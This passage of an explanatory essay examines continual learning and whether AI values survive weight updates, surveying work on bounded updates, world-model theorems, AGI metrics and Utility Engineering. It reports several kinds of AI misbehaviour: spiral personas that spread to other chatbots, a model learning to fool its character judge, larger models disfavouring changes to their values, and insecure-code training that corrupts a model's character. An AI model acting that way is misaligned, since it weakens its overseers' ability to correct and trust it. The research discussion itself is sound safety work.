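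The evidence for this is indirect. Some chatbot characters, called "spiral personas", have persuaded users to share prompts that make other chatbots adopt the same character. These characters spread through people, whereas a shared memory would let one copy reach the others directly. The hedge fund experiment shows that a model can pick up a changed goal from another agent's text, but the weaker agents there weren't trying to pass anything on.

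Text is more dangerous than weights in one respect, because files are easy to copy. An agent that keeps everything it has learned in text files could use them to start another agent with the same character, without stealing any weights. Testing is also difficult, because a developer can create an artificial memory as large as a real one, but it is much harder to reproduce months in which each note led to the next decision. Giving each customer's agent a separate memory would limit the spread of changed values, but the agents would learn less from each other.

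### Changing the weights within limits

Some proposals allow weight updates but try to keep the advantages of a fixed model. One limits how far the updates can move the model from the version its developer tested. Limiting KL divergence on a set of test prompts guarantees similar behaviour on those prompts and makes it likely on others like them. Limiting the size of the weight changes guarantees less, because *RL's Razor* found that some small changes did harm while some large ones did none.

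Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, bound each weight in a way that leaves the released file unchanged. Developers often store weights in a compressed form that allows only 16 values in each small block. Suppose that two neighbouring values are 0.20 and 0.30. Any number between 0.20 and 0.25 then rounds to 0.20, so training can move a weight from 0.20 to 0.23 and rounding will still give the original value. The method keeps each weight inside its range, or "cell", with this formula:

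new weight = released weight + M × tanh(s × update)

M is the room available in the cell, and s scales the update. Tanh stays between −1 and 1, so the weight can't leave its cell however long training lasts. In practice, the limited precision of stored numbers can cause exceptions, and in each of two long runs, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell.

Models updated from published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma learned 83% to 99% of a set of real facts. In two runs, an 8-billion-weight model learned six sets of facts in turn, with rehearsal, and kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set. It also became worse at learning, and in one run its score on newly taught facts fell from 0.761 for the first set to 0.376 for the last. The cells gradually fill up, and making more room requires rounding the weights again, which produces a new file.

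The method guarantees that the developer can subtract an update and recover the tested file exactly, but the updated model may still behave differently from the tested one. Liu and colleagues say that earlier test results don't carry over to the updated model. In one case, the model was useless at predicting text even though every weight was inside its cell. They also say that the cells could in principle hold a change in behaviour as well as facts, so the limits don't specifically protect values.

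The remaining proposal combines the regular character training that Subramani and colleagues imagined with a new round of tests before each release. The training makes the model's values more likely to survive, but the only guarantee is that every version users talk to has passed its developer's tests.

Byrnes doubts that character training would keep working as a model changed. He thinks it works now because in human writing, people who say they will be honest usually are. If every such promise in the pretraining text had come before a lie, training a model to promise honesty would teach it to lie. The further the weights move from their pretrained state, the less a developer can rely on the link between promising honesty and being honest. A separate model with fixed weights could score the changing model's character instead, but training on those scores might teach the changing model to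 fool the judge if the training were strong, or fail to reverse the drift if it were weak.

This objection is much more serious for a model that has changed over years than for one that has changed over a few weeks. A developer could reduce the problem by returning to the original weights every few months and retraining them on everything the model had learned since. The drift would then have less time to build up, but the developer would still have to remove any material that rewarded bad behaviour.

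## Whether greater generality makes the problem easier or harder

Keeping notes and regularly returning to a tested set of weights suits a system that does one kind of job for a few months. Developers are aiming for more general systems, which perform well across many tasks and environments, including unfamiliar ones. Greater generality might make the problem easier, because a system that can cope with almost anything may need a coherent picture of the world, and new facts would fit into such a picture more easily. But a general system may also have to keep learning after release, which would give its values many more chances to change.

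### What a capable agent must know about its world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. Here, a model gives the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Unlike Li and colleagues' definition of a world model, this one includes how the world changes.

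The proof recovers these chances from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. An examiner doesn't know this figure and can't look inside the robot, but she can give it goals. She asks it to push the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it presses a red button first and the door then opens at most r times, or if it presses a green button first and the door then opens more than r times.

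A competent robot picks whichever is more likely. It presses green if r is 6 or less, because the door will probably open more than r times, and red if r is 7. The examiner can infer from the switch at 7 that the door's chance of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more pushes would narrow the range. She can do the same for every other action in the building.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate, δ. An agent with δ = 0.1 achieves every goal at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would. If n is the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle, the error in the recovered model is limited by:

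error ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the sticky door and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 when n is 10 and 0.02 when n is 1,000. Goal length matters more than reliability here. Even an agent that succeeds at 1,000-step goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have the door's chance right to within 0.06. But the researchers also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no model.

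The guarantee is weak for rare events. For δ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 0.0015. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of the accident is smaller than the bound, so the agent could meet the theorem's standard without knowing that the accident can happen.

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model of the world. The model's average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

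The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though the world model recovered from an agent that acts at random is less accurate. Another version of the proof requires the agent to handle far fewer goals.

These results are compatible with the failures of the taxi networks, which produced impossible maps of Manhattan. Those networks had learned only to reach a destination. An agent general enough for the proof to apply would also have to handle requests such as passing through a certain junction ten times before going home.

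However, the theorem guarantees less than a developer would need to teach a system new facts. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains that an agent can choose good actions without an explicit model of the world, although it often has to capture relevant parts of the world implicitly. A network could store its knowledge of the door in many unconnected fragments, and the examiner could still reconstruct the right figure from its choices. To teach the network a new fact about the door, a developer would then have to change all of those fragments.

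The proof also assumes that the probabilities of events in the world never change. If a carpenter repairs the door, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot will notice. Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a model of cause and effect. Richens and colleagues conclude from the two results that adapting to a changed world requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Integrating new information requires the ability to adapt to change, which a system could lack even if it could pursue a very wide range of goals.

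The theorem also does not cover values. The examiner supplies the goals, and a robot with a perfect model of the building could use it equally well to help a nurse or a burglar.

### Whether a general system has to keep learning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that continual learning is a major obstacle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI as versatile as a person. He spent over a hundred hours trying to make language models useful for his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rates them five out of ten. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they noticed small things and improved, while the models stayed the same.

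Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching a child the saxophone. The child blows into it, listens and adjusts. Sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil longer written instructions would be hopeless, but users have to teach language models in roughly this way. He found that even the coding agent Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it. This is a good objection to relying on text memory, at least for skills that are hard to put into words.

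Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, made a related argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine AGI as a finished mind that can already do every job, because people themselves lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning to get it. He imagines releasing a system like a brilliant and eager 15-year-old, which would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor through trial and error. If he is right, the system would do most of its learning after its pre-release safety tests.

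Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed give a more general reason in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that an agent's approximations will always need updating. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but he and Javed have founded a company to build agents that keep learning, and experiments on forgetting don't yet justify his confidence.

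Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, according to Transformer. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

With a month of the year left, no public product or published method fits that description. Almost all released language models still have fixed weights, and Cursor's Composer, the main exception, learns in batches and only from coding. Patel's own forecast for 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, was more cautious. He expected companies to release something they would call continual learning, and he thought it would be progress, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Composer is roughly the kind of early version he expected.

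By February 2026, Amodei was questioning whether continual learning was necessary, although he said nobody knew yet. He also suggested that developers might make AI safe partly by leaving it out. Developers have that option only if a system can become general enough without continual learning.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human abilities into ten areas, based on a long-established theory from psychology, and gives each area 10% of the total score. One area is the missing ability, long-term memory storage, which means taking in new information from recent experience and keeping it. For example, a system might have to remember the gist of a story or keep following a user's correction without another reminder.

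GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for memory storage.

Equal weights may understate how serious that zero is, because a system with perfect scores elsewhere would still reach 90%. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, and says that current models use long context windows and retrieval to "fake persistence". *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses averages in which strengths can't make up for gaps. For example, GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 on four kinds of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8, but their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is zero because one score is zero. The paper gives it as 1.9, which suggests that the calculation replaced the zero with a very small number. A zero for long-term storage lowers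 the overall score in the same way.

The scores also support the opposite conclusion. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total more than doubled without any improvement in memory storage. The models of 2026 are much more capable still, and nearly all have fixed weights. The blogger thezvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress. Transformer quotes him as saying that models could have a "transformational impact" without continual learning. It also quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

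Patel replies, in an essay copied in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), that companies are building training environments to teach models how to use a web browser or Excel, but people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He concludes that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make all this preparation pointless, or AGI isn't imminent.

A third possibility is that a company trains a model on so many jobs in advance that it can do most of what people ask, then adds more jobs in the next release. Experience in 2026 suggests that this works better than Patel's argument implies. It works least well for jobs that depend on months of experience with one employer. Even the best memory system in *Continual Learning Bench* achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement from experience.

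The choice between these routes matters for values because a company that teaches its model new jobs before release can still choose the data and test the result. Patel expects copies of a system that learns on the job to pool what they learn, so a bad habit picked up at one employer could spread to the copies at all the others.

### Whether larger models forget less

More general models have usually been larger, and size seems to reduce forgetting. In 2022, Vinay Ramasesh, Aitor Lewkowycz and Ethan Dyer reported that large pretrained networks forgot much less than networks trained from scratch. The advantage grew with network size and the amount of pretraining data. In larger networks, the directions that represented different categories were also closer to perpendicular.

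The angles matter because they affect how far an update spreads. In a simple network whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, with inputs of equal length, one training step has this effect:

change in old answer = change in new answer × cosine of the angle between the two inputs

If the directions are at right angles, the cosine is zero and the old answer stays the same. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.1 in 100 dimensions and about ±0.01 in 10,000. A larger network therefore has more room to keep unrelated subjects apart, so training it on facts about lorries should do less damage to its answers about sparrows.

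Later results are less consistent. In 2023, Yun Luo and colleagues found that forgetting got worse as language models grew from about 1 billion to 7 billion weights. They suggested that this was because the larger models started with better scores, which left more room for decline.

The choice of measure can reverse such a comparison. Suppose a small model's score on a test with four options per question falls from 35% to 30%, while a large model's falls from 75% to 60%. The large model has lost three times as many points. But random guessing would score 25% on average, so the small model has lost half of its advantage over guessing, while the large model has lost only 30%.

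There is even less evidence on values. In the *VISA* experiments, the larger model drifted less after maths training, but the wording of the questions could explain the difference.

### Whether larger models have firmer values

A model could also keep its values better if they already formed a consistent system. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models for this consistency. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would be counted as indifferent.

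They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, another outcome has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

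More capable models fitted this pattern better. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, such as preferring a parrot to a holiday, the holiday to a bicycle and the bicycle to the parrot. Random choices among three outcomes would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. They also valued gambles closer to the average value of the possible results than less capable models did. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time.

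Consistent values can still be bad. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it might deny preferring one country's people to another's. More capable models also had more similar preferences, which the researchers attribute to overlapping pretraining data. If so, no developer chose some of the values that become firmer with scale.

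Mazeika and colleagues also had the models rate futures in which their preferences had reversed. Larger models rated these futures worse, especially when the reversal concerned a strong preference. The researchers call this a decline in corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, but they say it doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) notes that many people assume such answers only reflect biases in the training data, before it applies the same method to education. Mazeika and colleagues reply that mere biases wouldn't form such an orderly system. But very simple rules also produce orderly choices, which weakens this reply. A program that always preferred the shorter description would never produce a cycle of preferences, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. The results on gambles and open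 questions are harder to explain this way. However, the main method forces a choice between two written options, and a model may act differently when it carries out actual tasks.

The study also compared different companies' models, mostly by their scores on a test of general knowledge. The more capable models differed in training as well as size, so size may not be the only cause of the trend.

Training can still change a model's preferences even if they are consistent at a given moment. A model may have a preference against such changes, but it can't stop a developer from changing its weights. Mazeika and colleagues showed how readily preferences can change when they rewrote a model's utilities to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to situations outside the training data.

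### Why the two trends could pull apart

Scale could reduce forgetting and still make values easier to change, because a general model needs to keep unrelated things apart and treat related things alike. Chemistry and French have very little in common, so a model that has learned to separate them can learn one without disturbing the other. But it may represent both hiding a flaw in a program and hiding a drug's side effects as dishonesty. The cosine similarity would then be low for the first pair and high for the second.

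Suppose, with invented figures, that every pair of subjects in a small model has a cosine of 0.05, while in a larger model the cosine is 0.01 for unrelated subjects and 0.3 for different kinds of dishonesty. If the effect of training is proportional to the cosine, training both models to be somewhat more willing to hide flaws in code would disturb the larger model's French only a fifth as much as the smaller model's. But the larger model would be six times as likely to become more dishonest about medicine.

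Real networks are much more complicated, but this mechanism would explain why a few thousand examples of insecure code can change a model's whole character while leaving its abilities mostly intact. Experiments on narrow training gave mixed results on whether larger models are more prone to this change in character.

Developers can't simply train away this tendency to generalise broadly from a small update, because models need it to integrate new information. A model relies on it, for example, when it applies a new safety procedure in situations nobody described. It also helps developers repair misalignment. In one case, training on 120 examples of good health advice almost eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Sutskever suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the difficulty of teaching AI human values may be a case of unreliable generalisation. A system that generalised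 as well as people do might learn those values more reliably, though he said that such questions were still unanswerable.

People give some reason for hope, since they are the most general learners known and keep many of their desires through a lifetime of learning. In the same interview, Patel gave the example of the desire for successful partners, which evolved long before modern careers existed. It still works because the rest of the brain keeps learning what success means, so the aim can stay the same while people's understanding of the world changes. Sutskever replied that he knew of no good explanation for how evolution had encoded such high-level social desires so quickly, so developers can't yet copy the method.

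To test whether scale helps, researchers could train several sizes of the same model on the same months of work, then separately measure how much each model's unrelated skills declined and how far its new habits spread to morally similar situations. If scale has opposite effects on the two, the largest model should lose the least skill and change the most in those situations. Whether that change was good or bad would depend on what the work had rewarded.
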